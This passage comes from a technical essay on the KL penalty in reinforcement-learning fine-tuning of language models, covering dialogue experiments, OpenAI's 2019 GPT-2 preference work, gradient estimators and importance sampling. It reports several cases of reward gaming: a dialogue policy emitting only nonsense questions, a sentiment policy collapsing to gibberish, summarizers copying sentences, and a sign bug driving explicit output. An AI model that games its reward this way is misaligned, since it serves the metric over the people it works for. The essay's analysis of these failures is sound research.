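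The Ψ version appears in *Way Off-Policy* as equations 8 and 9. Equation 8 is Sequence Tutor's equation for Ψ with the discount included, and equation 9 gives the policy as

π\*(a|s) = exp(Ψ\*(s,a))

This is the Boltzmann form of the optimum, in which each probability is an exponential of a value, but the normalizing term is missing. As printed, the probabilities add up to one only if the log-sum is zero. In the three-output example of the first section, at β = 1, they would add up to Z, or 2.38. The omission is evidently a slip. Jaques and colleagues had written the same line with a proportionality sign in 2017, and a softmax layer, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, does the division automatically. So in 2019, as in 2017, the researchers had the closed-form optimum for each token and trained a network to satisfy its equations.

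Dialogue complicates the closed form because the user may answer a finished reply in many ways, whereas appending a word to a reply has only one possible result. Applied to whole conversations, ρ·exp(r/β)/Z would also make pleasant answers from the user more probable, which no chatbot can do by choosing its own words. The token equations avoid this problem as long as training averages the log-sum over the answers that users actually gave.

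The discount factor γ was 0.5, as it had been for melodies, so the solution again differs from the undiscounted π\*. A low discount factor has an extra advantage in offline training, because an error that recurs at every step can accumulate to 1/(1 − γ) times its size, which is twice its size at γ = 0.5 and a hundred times at γ = 0.99. The drawback is the same short horizon as with melodies.

Two further devices make the values more cautious or the reference model more suitable. The first uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. The team ran the target network five times with different units off and took the lowest of the five values:

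Q(s′,a′) = min over i = 1…5 of Q_target(s′,a′; d_i)

where s′ is the conversation so far, a′ is a possible next word and d_i records which units are off in run i. The five runs should agree where the network has seen plenty of data and disagree where it hasn't, so the minimum penalizes uncertain values. The authors present this as a more efficient alternative to double Q-learning, which uses a second network to check the first. The deduction is fairly small, however. The lowest of five normal draws averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, compared with the 4.0 that a maximum over the whole vocabulary adds.

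The second device is a model-averaged reference, a weighted average of the models that had written the replies in the batch. Scott Fujimoto, the first author of the BCQ paper, suggested model averaging to the team. It suits the second motive well, because keeping the policy where its value estimates are reliable requires a ρ that resembles whatever produced the data. For keeping text fluent, ρ should instead be the best language model available. The follow-up paper does not describe averaging, and argues that an existing language model predicts plausible words better than a model learned from a small batch could.

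### What the raters thought

Ninety people tested the trained models by chatting with them and gave 718 ratings. Each rating consisted of scores from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so totals could range from 5 to 35. Batch Q is ordinary Q-learning on the batch, without a penalty.

| Model | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
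| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch Q with the dropout bound | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| KL-control Q | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL-control Ψ | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The right-hand column comes from the follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), which used a simpler reference model and different rewards. In 2019, the two KL-control models together scored significantly higher than the other trained models (F = 4.781, p < .05). Batch Q's total of 11.91 in the first experiment looks like a misprint, because the five scores listed in the follow-up's appendix add up to 10.92. The lower total would put Batch Q slightly below the version with the dropout bound instead of above it. The advantage of KL-control holds with either total.

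Without a KL penalty, Batch Q learned to collect the reward for asking questions by producing only questions, and every turn ran to the full 30 tokens. Many of the questions, such as "where did you say to me?", made no sense. According to the 2020 paper, the reward was half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, so the extra length earned nothing. Overestimation could explain the length, since the model ends a reply only if its value estimate for stopping is higher than its noisy estimates for all 20,000 alternatives, but the team did not test this explanation.

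*Way Off-Policy* acknowledges in a footnote that the trained models' quality ratings did not improve on those of the reference model. The appendix of the 2020 paper gives the reference model's score as 18.59, nearly 4 points above the best trained model. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (16.83 to 20.35 against 12.85 to 16.49), so the footnote understates the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty limits the damage from offline Q-learning, but people still preferred the model without that training.

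### The 2020 follow-up

For the second paper, Jaques and colleagues had about three times as much data, 45,179 pairs after they removed profanities, one-character responses and invalid inputs. Users could vote individual replies up or down, and the team now kept only rewards that were higher for upvoted replies. This excluded conversation length, which they had used as a reward with the earlier reference model. The eight remaining rewards included the user's sentiment and laughter, the similarity between the user's words and the bot's, and the absence of repetition.

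Eighty new raters gave 600 ratings. The KL-control models again beat the other trained models, more clearly than before (F = 7.328, p < .005), and again fell well short of the reference model. The two KL-control versions switched order, and their intervals overlapped both times, so neither experiment shows that the log-sum works better than the maximum. There is also little evidence that the dropout bound helps. The paper attributes modest gains in fluency to it, but in the main table, adding it to Batch Q lowers fluency from 2.85 to 2.15.

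Training had its intended effect on a standardized measure of the sentiment and laughter that a bot drew from its users, with KL-control Ψ scoring 0.25 and the reference model −0.04. Users laughed more with KL-control Ψ but rated it lower. The biggest drop in ratings was for diversity, from 4.05 for the reference model to 2.65 and 2.30 for the KL-control models, which repeated themselves within and across replies. Jaques and colleagues suspect that with so little data the models settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. They conclude that their rewards do not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

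Another explanation, suggested by the closed form, is that the trained networks were probably some distance from π\*, because of the discount, remaining errors in the values, or both. The weights of the eight rewards add up to one, and the weight for asking a question is 0.10. A reply that earns the full point for a question therefore adds 0.1/2 = 0.05 to the exponent at c = 2, which raises its odds by about 5%. If the other rewards had a similar scale, π\* would produce replies almost exactly like the reference model's, and raters would hardly notice a difference, but they noticed a large one. The team tracked the KL divergence from the reference model, which grew quickly and continuously without the penalty and stayed lower with it, but they did not measure the distance to π\*.

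They also trained eight separate models, one on each reward. All got higher totals than the Ψ model in the table, and the best, trained to avoid repetition, reached 15.48, close to the reference model's 16.03. They argue that signals such as sentiment work better than votes because users rarely voted. Their ratings support this only weakly, since the model trained on votes came third at 14.53 and the differences between the top scores are well within the margins of error.

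### Tests outside dialogue

The follow-up's appendix reports experiments on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, with 50 runs per condition. On the cart problem, the penalized method outperformed Batch Q, DBCQ, plain imitation and the policy that had generated the data. Batch Q failed to learn when the data came only from an expert. This fits the account of extrapolation error, because an expert rarely makes mistakes, so its data show little about their consequences.

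Unlike a true KL penalty, the penalty in these experiments gave its two terms different weights, 0.5 for log ρ and 0.1 for log π. If the reward has a weight of one, the optimal policy for a single choice is proportional to ρ⁵·exp(10r), which favors the reference model's most likely actions much more strongly than the optimum under a true KL penalty would.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) got less favorable results when they independently tested KL-control Ψ with the dropout bound on nine Atari games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They estimated ρ from 10 million steps taken by a single partly trained agent, and they wrote out the policy with its normalizing sum. The method often started well and then collapsed. It kept working in the two games where its value estimates stayed stable. In the others, the estimates diverged downward, although the method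 was designed to correct overestimation.

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that more tuning might have kept it stable. The discount factor seems a likely cause of the instability, though they did not test this. They used 0.99, whereas the dialogue team had used 0.5. Always taking the lowest of five estimates introduces a downward error at each step, which can accumulate a hundredfold with a discount factor of 0.99 but only twofold with 0.5.

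A simpler rule, their new discrete version of BCQ, won in all nine games. It considers only actions with at least 30% of the probability of the most likely action, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. They describe the DBCQ used in the dialogue experiments as naïve, so its poor ratings are weak evidence about BCQ in general. Even the new version mostly just matched the agent that had supplied the data, with that agent's exploration noise removed, and they call this closer to robust imitation than to true batch reinforcement learning.

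### Why the team trained offline

The abstract of *Way Off-Policy* justifies learning from a fixed batch on the grounds that data from human interaction are expensive and that developers must be able to test a model before it interacts with people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial that uses this work as an example, adds that training through live conversation would be exceedingly tedious, especially early on, when the model mostly produces nonsense. The 2020 paper warns that a model that learns from the public while talking to them may pick up abusive language, and cites the chatbot that Microsoft deleted in 2016 after users made it offensive within 24 hours. With a fixed batch, developers can filter the conversations before training and examine the model before releasing it.

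The team could also reuse the fixed batch of conversations for rewards devised later, computing each reward from the transcripts and training another model in about 30 minutes on one graphics card. With on-policy training, they would have needed new conversations for every reward that depends on how users respond.

None of these reasons is about the mathematics of the penalty. The authors did not claim that off-policy learning gets closer to π\*, and their choice of Q-learning followed from the data they could afford. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, accepted the case for offline data but not the training procedure. They object that consulting a reference model's probabilities during training adds complexity and another source of error that compounds. Their method learns the values without those probabilities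 and brings in the reference model only when generating text, where the probability of a word is proportional to

ρ(a|s)·exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β )

This has the same form as the token formula for π\*, with ρ trained to imitate the dataset. Unlike soft values, though, the values here approximate the best outcome the data support.

The cost of collecting human reactions rules out on-policy training only if a human has to supply each one. Some of the rewards, such as the one for asking questions, depend only on the bot's text, and a second network can learn to predict the others. Jaques and colleagues mention a 2019 system by Shin and colleagues that trained a dialogue model on-policy against a predictor of user sentiment, but they object that such a system cannot learn directly from what users do. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, who cite the dialogue work, chose to train against a predictor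 less than three months after *Way Off-Policy* appeared.

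## The KL penalty in OpenAI's fine-tuning from human preferences, 2019

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. They credit the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and colleagues with the idea of "a KL constraint" that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Ziegler and colleagues kept the objective of the melody and dialogue papers, the expected reward minus β·KL(π‖ρ), but changed the learning algorithm. They updated the policy directly with PPO, using outputs it had just generated, instead of deriving it from learned values. They also set the discount factor to 1, whereas the earlier models had used 0.5. Without discounting, the objective's optimum is π\*.

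Two of the four tasks were to continue a passage from a novel, one in a positive style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and to summarize Reddit posts.

### From comparisons to a reward

For each prompt, workers hired through the labeling company Scale AI read four outputs and picked the best. An earlier version of the experiment asked them to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted during training as the workers got used to the policy's changing outputs.

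The reward model is a copy of the pretrained language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to predict people's choices, on the assumption that they pick output b out of four with probability

P(b) = exp(r(x,y_b)) / Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i))

Adding the same number to all four rewards leaves P(b) unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt. This does not matter here, because the constant also cancels out of π\*.

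Ziegler and colleagues then shifted and scaled the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's outputs. One unit of reward is therefore one standard deviation, and each nat of KL divergence reduces the objective by β standard deviations. For news summaries they used β = 0.1. If one output scores one standard deviation higher than another, its odds relative to the other are then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher under π\* than under the reference model. For Reddit posts they used β = 0.03, which makes the factor about 3 × 10¹⁴. If training gets close to the optimum, penalties this weak allow differences in reward to outweigh almost any difference in probability under the reference model.

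### The purposes of the penalty

PPO receives the modified reward

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

whose average is the penalized objective J. The paper gives three purposes for the second term. It serves as an entropy bonus, because its −β·log π part rewards variety. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. If people have compared only outputs of the original model, the reward model has learned nothing about very different text, and its scores there may be meaningless. Finally, in the style tasks the penalty is part of the task definition, because the workers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

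A penalty that only makes up for an unreliable reward model could shrink as the reward model improves. In the style tasks, however, even a perfect measure of how happy a text sounds would not make a policy continue the story it was given, so π\* is much closer to being the actual goal, as it was for the melodies in Sequence Tutor.

To show what happens without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on the mock reward described earlier, the score of a classifier that recognizes positive reviews. The policory's outputs reached a mean score of +8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive, but they were gibberish. The paper prints two samples for each of three unrelated story openings, and all six contain the same words, beginning with "These These These sound flowed instantly". The policy had evidently collapsed onto a single output and ignored the prompt.

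A second policy, trained with an entropy bonus but no KL penalty, also reached about +8.0 and wrote gibberish, though with more variation in the words. Entropy alone doesn't help because, up to a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty toward a reference model that gives every string of tokens the same probability. The closed-form optimum is then proportional to exp(r/β), with no ρ in it. Almost all of the roughly 10¹¹³ possible continuations are nonsense, so a high-entropy policy will write nonsense unless the reward itself favors coherent text.

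So the penalty must do more than preserve entropy, but the experiment can't separate its other two purposes. Strings of repeated adverbs fail to continue the story, and they are also so unlike the Amazon reviews the classifier was trained on that its scores for them are meaningless.

### The penalty token by token

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) examines the code that OpenAI released with the paper. The code samples a complete output from the policy π, then computes each token's log ratio, which is its log-probability under π minus its log-probability under ρ. Each token's reward is −β times its log ratio, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole output.

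In Hugging Face's example, the prompt is "usually", the policy continues with ", he would", and the reward model scores this 0.4. The log-probabilities come from GPT-2 before and after a hypothetical update. The last column uses β = 0.15, the starting value in the style tasks.

| Token | log ρ | log π | Log ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.321 | −3.653 | −0.332 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.998 | −5.041 | −0.043 | 0.006 |
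| would | −3.869 | −3.234 | 0.635 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |
| Sum | −12.188 | −11.927 | 0.261 | 0.361 |

The blog post omits the minus sign that the paper's formula requires in front of β. The policy has become less likely than the reference model to write the comma, so the comma gets a small bonus when it appears. The word "would" has become more likely, so it gets a penalty. The rewards for the whole output add up to R = 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.261.

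PPO credits each token with the total reward from that point on, because a token can't affect earlier rewards. With no discounting, the comma gets credit for 0.361, "he" for 0.311 and "would" for 0.305. A second output of the network, called the value head, predicts these totals, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual total and the prediction.

The log ratio of a single output is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible outputs, but averaging the log ratio over a batch of samples gives an estimate that is correct on average and needs only one extra pass through the reference model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the same sample-based calculation and writes that most implementations still used a KL penalty toward a reference model as of 2026.

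The log-probabilities must come from the distribution that the program samples from. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. They applied the same temperature to ρ by dividing the network's raw outputs by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. When Hugging Face left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

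The code also divides the token rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. This scales the score and the penalty by the same factor, so it does not change the balance between them or the effective β.

### Why the log ratio belongs in the reward

The network's weights affect the KL divergence in two ways. They change the log ratio of each output, and they change how often the policy produces that output. Differentiating π·log(π/ρ) with the product rule gives one term for each effect:

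∇KL(π‖ρ) = E_π[ log(π/ρ)·∇log π ] + E_π[ ∇log π ]

The last average is zero, as in the analysis of REINVENT above. In what remains, the log ratio multiplies ∇log π, just as the reward does in a policy gradient. A program can therefore subtract β·log(π/ρ) from the score, treat the result as a fixed number, and get the correct gradient on average without differentiating the penalty.

If a programmer instead adds the log ratio to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, the software differentiates the log ratios of outputs the policy has already sampled. This omits the effect of the weights on which outputs the policy samples. The remaining gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so the penalty adds noise to training and does nothing to keep the policy near ρ.

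Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence usually gives the wrong gradient, and they cite the release by Ziegler and colleagues as an example. They seem to be mistaken about the release, since both Ziegler and colleagues' formula for R and Hugging Face's account of the code put the log ratio in the reward.

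Half the square of the log ratio does work as a loss term. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that its derivative is log(π/ρ)·∇log π, the same as the reward version produces. They present this equivalence as new, but the squared loss that REINVENT had used for molecules since 2017 reduces to twice this term when every molecule scores zero. They also write that Jaques and her team noted in 2019, without proof, that adding the penalty to the reward might be equivalent to adding it to the loss.

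Much of the recent work on this question responds to GRPO, a training algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO puts another estimate of the KL divergence in the loss, which John Schulman had described in a 2020 blog post and which is usually called k3:

k3 = ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π)

The average of k3 under π is the KL divergence, and k3 is never negative and often varies less from sample to sample than the log ratio. But differentiating k3 multiplies ∇log π by 1 − ρ/π instead of the correct log(π/ρ). The two multipliers nearly agree when π and ρ are close. If the policy has made a token a hundred times more likely than the reference model does, the correct multiplier is 4.6, but k3's is only 0.99. If the policy has made it a hundred times less likely, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3's is −99. Liu and colleagues conclude that using k3 in the loss restrains the policy too weakly in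 the first case and risks explosive updates in the second.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the options in practice in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers and testing four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient of the penalty | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|
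| Log ratio in the reward | Gradient of KL(π‖ρ) | Stable |
| Log ratio in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Gradient of KL(ρ‖π) for each next token | Stable |

The formula for k3 probably explains the collapse when k3 is used in the reward. An output that the policy writes ten times less often than the reference model gets a penalty of 6.7, while one that it writes ten times more often gets a penalty of 1.4. The penalty therefore makes the first kind of output even rarer, which raises its penalty further. The log ratio gives −2.3 and +2.3 in these two cases, so it pushes the policy back toward the reference model from either side.

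Of the two stable methods, putting the log ratio in the reward worked better than putting k3 in the loss. Qwen scored on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, while Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. These results favor the 2019 arrangement for optimization, but they provide little evidence about how well either penalty would protect against a faulty reward model, because the experiments used automatically checked answers rather than a reward model trained on human judgments.

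Putting the penalty in the reward has another advantage for PPO. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so after the first pass the outputs came from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, up to a limit. Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty inside the reward gets the same correction, while a separate term in the loss needs its own, which implementations commonly omit.

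Shah and colleagues also trained on outputs from much older versions of the policy, which biases the gradient of all four penalties. The same two methods remained stable, and putting the log ratio in the reward again gave the better final scores.

### Controlling β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. Since ρ, r and β determine a single optimal policy π\*, and therefore a single KL divergence, the runs can't all have reached the optimum if they shared a reward model.

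For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and let β vary. After each batch, a controller computes the relative error, limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and adjusts β in proportion:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_new = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

If the target is 6 nats, β is 0.15, and the KL divergence in the latest batch is 9 nats, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the divergence in the next batch is 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%, to about 0.1545. β keeps rising until the divergence is back at 6 nats. At the start of training the divergence is zero, so β falls by 2% per batch.

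Because of the limit on how much β can change per batch, it needs at least about 35 batches to double, so one noisy measurement can't change it much. A style run had 2 million outputs in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, which was enough time for larger corrections. In the released code, the factor of 0.1 is the number of steps divided by a "horizon" of 10,000. If the steps are the outputs in a batch, this gives 0.1024.

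The KL targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Continuations were 24 tokens long, so this averages only 0.42 nats per token, a factor of about 1.5.

Fixing the KL divergence instead of β doesn't change the form of the solution. The distribution with the highest reward at a given divergence is still proportional to ρ·exp(r/β), and the controller in effect searches for the β that produces the chosen divergence.

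According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training library TRL has since deleted the controller, and developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL penalty at all. Another training library, verl, still offers the controller alongside a fixed β.

### What the human labelers preferred

With the penalty in place, the style tasks needed little human data. Labelers preferred continuations from models fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to those from the original model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure is based on 1,024 story excerpts and a majority vote of three people. Models trained with 20,000 comparisons did about equally well, as did models whose new outputs people kept labeling during training.

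The sentiment policy also beat the one trained on the review classifier in 77% of cases. The sentiment policy's continuations are coherent but a little repetitive. In one excerpt, three visitors approach the counter of a police station, and in all three sampled continuations someone smiles at them.

Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and gave a more mixed result. Labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the original model's 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 91% for news. They also preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to ones written by people, 96% and 84% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labelers slightly preferred a much simpler method to the fine-tuned model, which was to copy the first three sentences of the source.

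Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the fine-tuned model to be free of unsupported claims, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the accompanying blog post, also attributes the copying to labelers wanting to work quickly, since they can quickly check whether a summary copies the source. The researchers themselves thought the human-written summaries were better.

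The KL penalty could do little to prevent copying, because the reference model already copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries. Raising this share to 97.5% can add as little as 2.3 nats of KL divergence per sentence, which at β = 0.1 subtracts less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the reward. The penalty in Sequence Tutor had failed to prevent simple molecules for much the same reason.

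The KL penalty doesn't fully explain the copying, though. When Ziegler and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the model trained on human-written summaries, the resulting model copied only 30% of its news sentences, even though its starting model copied about twice as often as the original model. Labelers preferred the model that copied more in 74% of cases.

### The sign error

During the project, a code change accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model instead optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

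This sounds odd at first, since a penalty with the wrong sign should drive the policy away from the reference model. The account makes sense if the bug reversed the whole modified reward R and also the penalty inside it. The two reversals then cancel for the penalty but not for the score, and training maximizes

−E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖ρ)

The optimum is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β), which favors fluent text that the reward model scores low. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest that labelers should have had a way to stop the training, like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

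## The optimum as a yardstick and the choice of PPO, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues knew the closed-form optimum and printed it. It appears in their experiment with mock sentiment, where a review classifier supplies the reward and they could compute it exactly for any output. They write that under a constraint on the KL divergence, the optimal policy has the form

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

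The proportionality sign stands in for the division by Z(x). They neither derived the formula nor cited anyone for it, which suggests they considered it standard. They used it to estimate how much reward an ideal policy would earn and compared this with what PPO had achieved, but they didn't train on it.

### Estimating the best possible reward

For a given prompt and a given β, they sampled a large number of continuations from ρ and reweighted them by exp(r/β). Written out, the estimate is

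E_π\*[r] ≈ Σ_i w_i·r_i / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = exp(r_i/β)

where r_i is the reward of the i-th continuation. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each continuation already turns up as often as ρ produces it, so the weight only has to supply the other factor in the formula for π\*. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes Z.

The comparison also requires the KL divergence between π\* and ρ. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained it, but it can be estimated from the same samples. Since log(π\*/ρ) equals r/β − log Z, the divergence is the average reward under π\* divided by β, minus log Z, and the average weight is an estimate of Z. Each value of β gives one KL divergence and one reward, so repeating the calculation for many values traces a curve of the highest reward available at each divergence from the reference model.

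A PPO run gives a single point on or below this curve. By the identity in the first section, the policy's J falls short of the maximum by β·KL(π‖π\*). If the policy has the same divergence from ρ as π\* does, the two penalties are equal and the whole shortfall is in the reward. Dividing the vertical gap between the point and the curve by β then gives KL(π‖π\*), the policy's remaining distance from the optimum in nats. In the three-output example at β = 1, the optimum has a reward of 1.55 at a divergence of 0.68 nats, so a policy with a reward of 1.35 at the same divergence is 0.20 nats from π\*.

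Ziegler and colleagues made the comparison for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After training on 2 million continuations, PPO's reward was still significantly below the estimated optimum. Training for longer than the researchers normally did largely closed the gap, so PPO can get close to π\* on this task.

The main experiments also used 2 million continuations, so their policies probably stopped short of the optimum too. This is an extrapolation, because those experiments used a larger model and rewards learned from human labels, and the paper doesn't compare their policies with the optimum. But it fits the spread in KL divergence between the paper's runs with the same β.

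The policies kept earning more reward as they moved further from the reference model, but their text became less natural. Beyond a certain distance, the researchers could not compare the policies with the optimum because they could not "afford to approximate" it by sampling. They don't say how much sampling would have been too much.

### What sampling from the optimum costs

A simple filter shows how the number of samples needed grows with KL divergence. Before showing continuations to labelers, Ziegler and colleagues discarded any that had no period between the 16th and 24th tokens, and sampled again. If a share p of the reference model's outputs passes such a filter, getting one takes 1/p attempts on average. Filtering multiplies the probability of each acceptable output by 1/p, so the filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p). The average number of attempts is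 therefore exactly exp(KL). If one output in four passes, the divergence is about 1.4 nats and sampling takes four attempts on average.

The optimum reweights outputs gradually instead of accepting or rejecting them, but it requires a similar amount of sampling. The outputs that π\* makes at least k times as probable as ρ does have a total probability of at most 1/k under ρ, since otherwise their total probability under π\* would exceed one. Sampling from ρ therefore finds such an output at most once in k attempts on average. The logarithm of the ratio π\*/ρ has an average of KL(π\*‖ρ) under π\*, so a typical output of the optimum is around exp(KL) times as probable under π\* as under ρ.

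Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, under a condition on how much the log ratio varies. They prove similar results for the version that divides by the sum of the weights, and for distributions of the same exponential form as π\*.

Applying this rule to the KL targets in the 2019 paper gives the numbers in the table below. Ziegler and colleagues do not report these numbers.

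| KL target | Use in the 2019 paper | Samples per prompt, exp(KL) | Samples for 1,024 prompts | Prompts covered by 2 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nats | Descriptive style, human labels | 403 | 413,000 | 4,960 |
| 8 nats | Mock sentiment, learning curves | 2,981 | 3.1 million | 671 |
| 10 nats | Positive style, human labels | 22,026 | 22.6 million | 91 |

The same number of samples is also enough to generate text approximately from π\*. One draws a large batch from ρ, computes the weights, and picks one output with probability proportional to its weight. This requires no training but is very slow. At 10 nats, the reference model must generate about 529,000 tokens to produce a single 24-token continuation, and as many again for the next prompt.

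A trained policy generates only one 24-token continuation per prompt. The search happens once, during training, and each output afterwards takes the same compute as one from the original model. Reweighting at 10 nats would use up PPO's 2 million training continuations after only 91 prompts. PPO also has to compute gradients, so training starts to save compute somewhat after 91 prompts, but any model in regular use would soon pass that point.

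The case for training is weaker at a KL of 6 nats. Labelers judged the descriptive style on 1,024 story excerpts. Sampling from the optimum by reweighting would have taken 413,000 continuations for all of them, about a fifth as many as a training run, so the amount of sampling alone didn't rule out that approach.

For summaries, the penalties were so weak that sampling was almost certainly impossible. Suppose that, for each prompt, the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then the rewards under π\* follow the same distribution shifted up by 1/β, and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). With β = 0.1, the value used for news summaries, the divergence is 50 nats, which would require about 5 × 10²¹ samples per summary. Real rewards surely can't average ten standard deviations above the reference model's mean, so the true divergence must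 be lower, but even 20 nats would require nearly 500 million samples.

### How far to trust these estimates

The exponential rule is accurate only to an order of magnitude. If s is the typical variation in the log ratio, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required number of samples lies between exp(KL − O(s)) and exp(KL + O(s)). *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that their theorems are more precise than the single threshold in their abstract. For π\*, s is the standard deviation of the reward under the optimum, divided by β. A weak penalty therefore makes the required number of samples both larger and more uncertain.

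If rewards are normally distributed, exp(KL) samples are usually too few to include an output that scores as high as π\*'s average. At 10 nats, that average is 4.47 standard deviations above the reference model's. Only about one in 258,000 of the reference model's outputs scores this high, so a batch of 22,000 would usually contain none. At 6 nats, about one in 3,800 does, but the table gives only 403 samples.

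Prompts also differ in how many nats they require. If half require 4 nats and half 8, the average is 6 nats, but the average number of samples per prompt is about 1,500, because the harder prompts account for nearly all the samples. The figures in the table are therefore closer to minimums.

Estimates from too few samples can also look more reliable than they are. Suppose, in the three-output example at β = 0.5, that ten draws from ρ give the first output seven times and the second three times. The third output is missing from 60% of batches of this size. The estimated reward of π\* is then 0.76 instead of 2.74, and the estimated KL divergence is 0.45 nats instead of 2.37. The highest reward a policy can actually achieve at 0.45 nats from ρ is about 1.3, so the whole curve estimated from this batch would be too low.

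The usual check doesn't catch the mistake. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines an effective sample size as the number of samples divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. In the example this gives 6.4 out of 10, which looks acceptable. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that such checks are likely to fail because they rely on the estimate being checked. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many repetitions, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below some threshold such as 1%. Here a single draw of the second output has 25% of the total weight, so their test would reject the estimate. They admit that one can construct cases where this test fails too.

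The effective sample size can never be less than one, so N samples can never give an estimated KL divergence above log N. With 400 samples per prompt, the estimated curve of the optimum has to end before 6 nats, however high the rewards are. If Ziegler and colleagues had too few samples toward the end of their curve, the estimated optimum there would be too low and PPO would look closer to it than it was. They describe the sample only as large and give no error estimate for the curve. Their finding of a gap is therefore better supported than their finding that longer training largely closed it.

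### The optimum at OpenAI in 2017

Two years earlier, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), all affiliated with OpenAI, had worked through the same objective in detail in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They begin with a single choice of action, an expected reward, and a penalty for KL divergence from what they call a reference policy. Within six equations they derive the closed-form optimum, including its normalizing constant, and the full identity from the first section.

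Schulman and colleagues then ask how an agent should approach π\* when it has to discover the rewards by trying actions. It can adjust the policy directly by following the gradient of J. Or it can learn a value function q that predicts the reward of each action, and use the policy that would be optimal if q were correct:

π(y) = ρ(y)·exp( (q(y) − v)/β )

Here v is β times the logarithm of the normalizing constant. Rearranging this gives q(y) = v + β·log(π(y)/ρ(y)). Value learning usually minimizes half the squared error of the prediction, which one can now write without q:

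½·[ v + β·log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − r(y) ]²

When the agent samples its actions from π, the average gradient of this loss splits into two parts. One is −β·∇J, so a step that reduces the loss also raises the penalized objective, as a policy gradient step would. The other moves v toward the policy's current penalized reward. At the optimum, v equals β·log Z and the loss is zero for every output, apart from any randomness in the reward.

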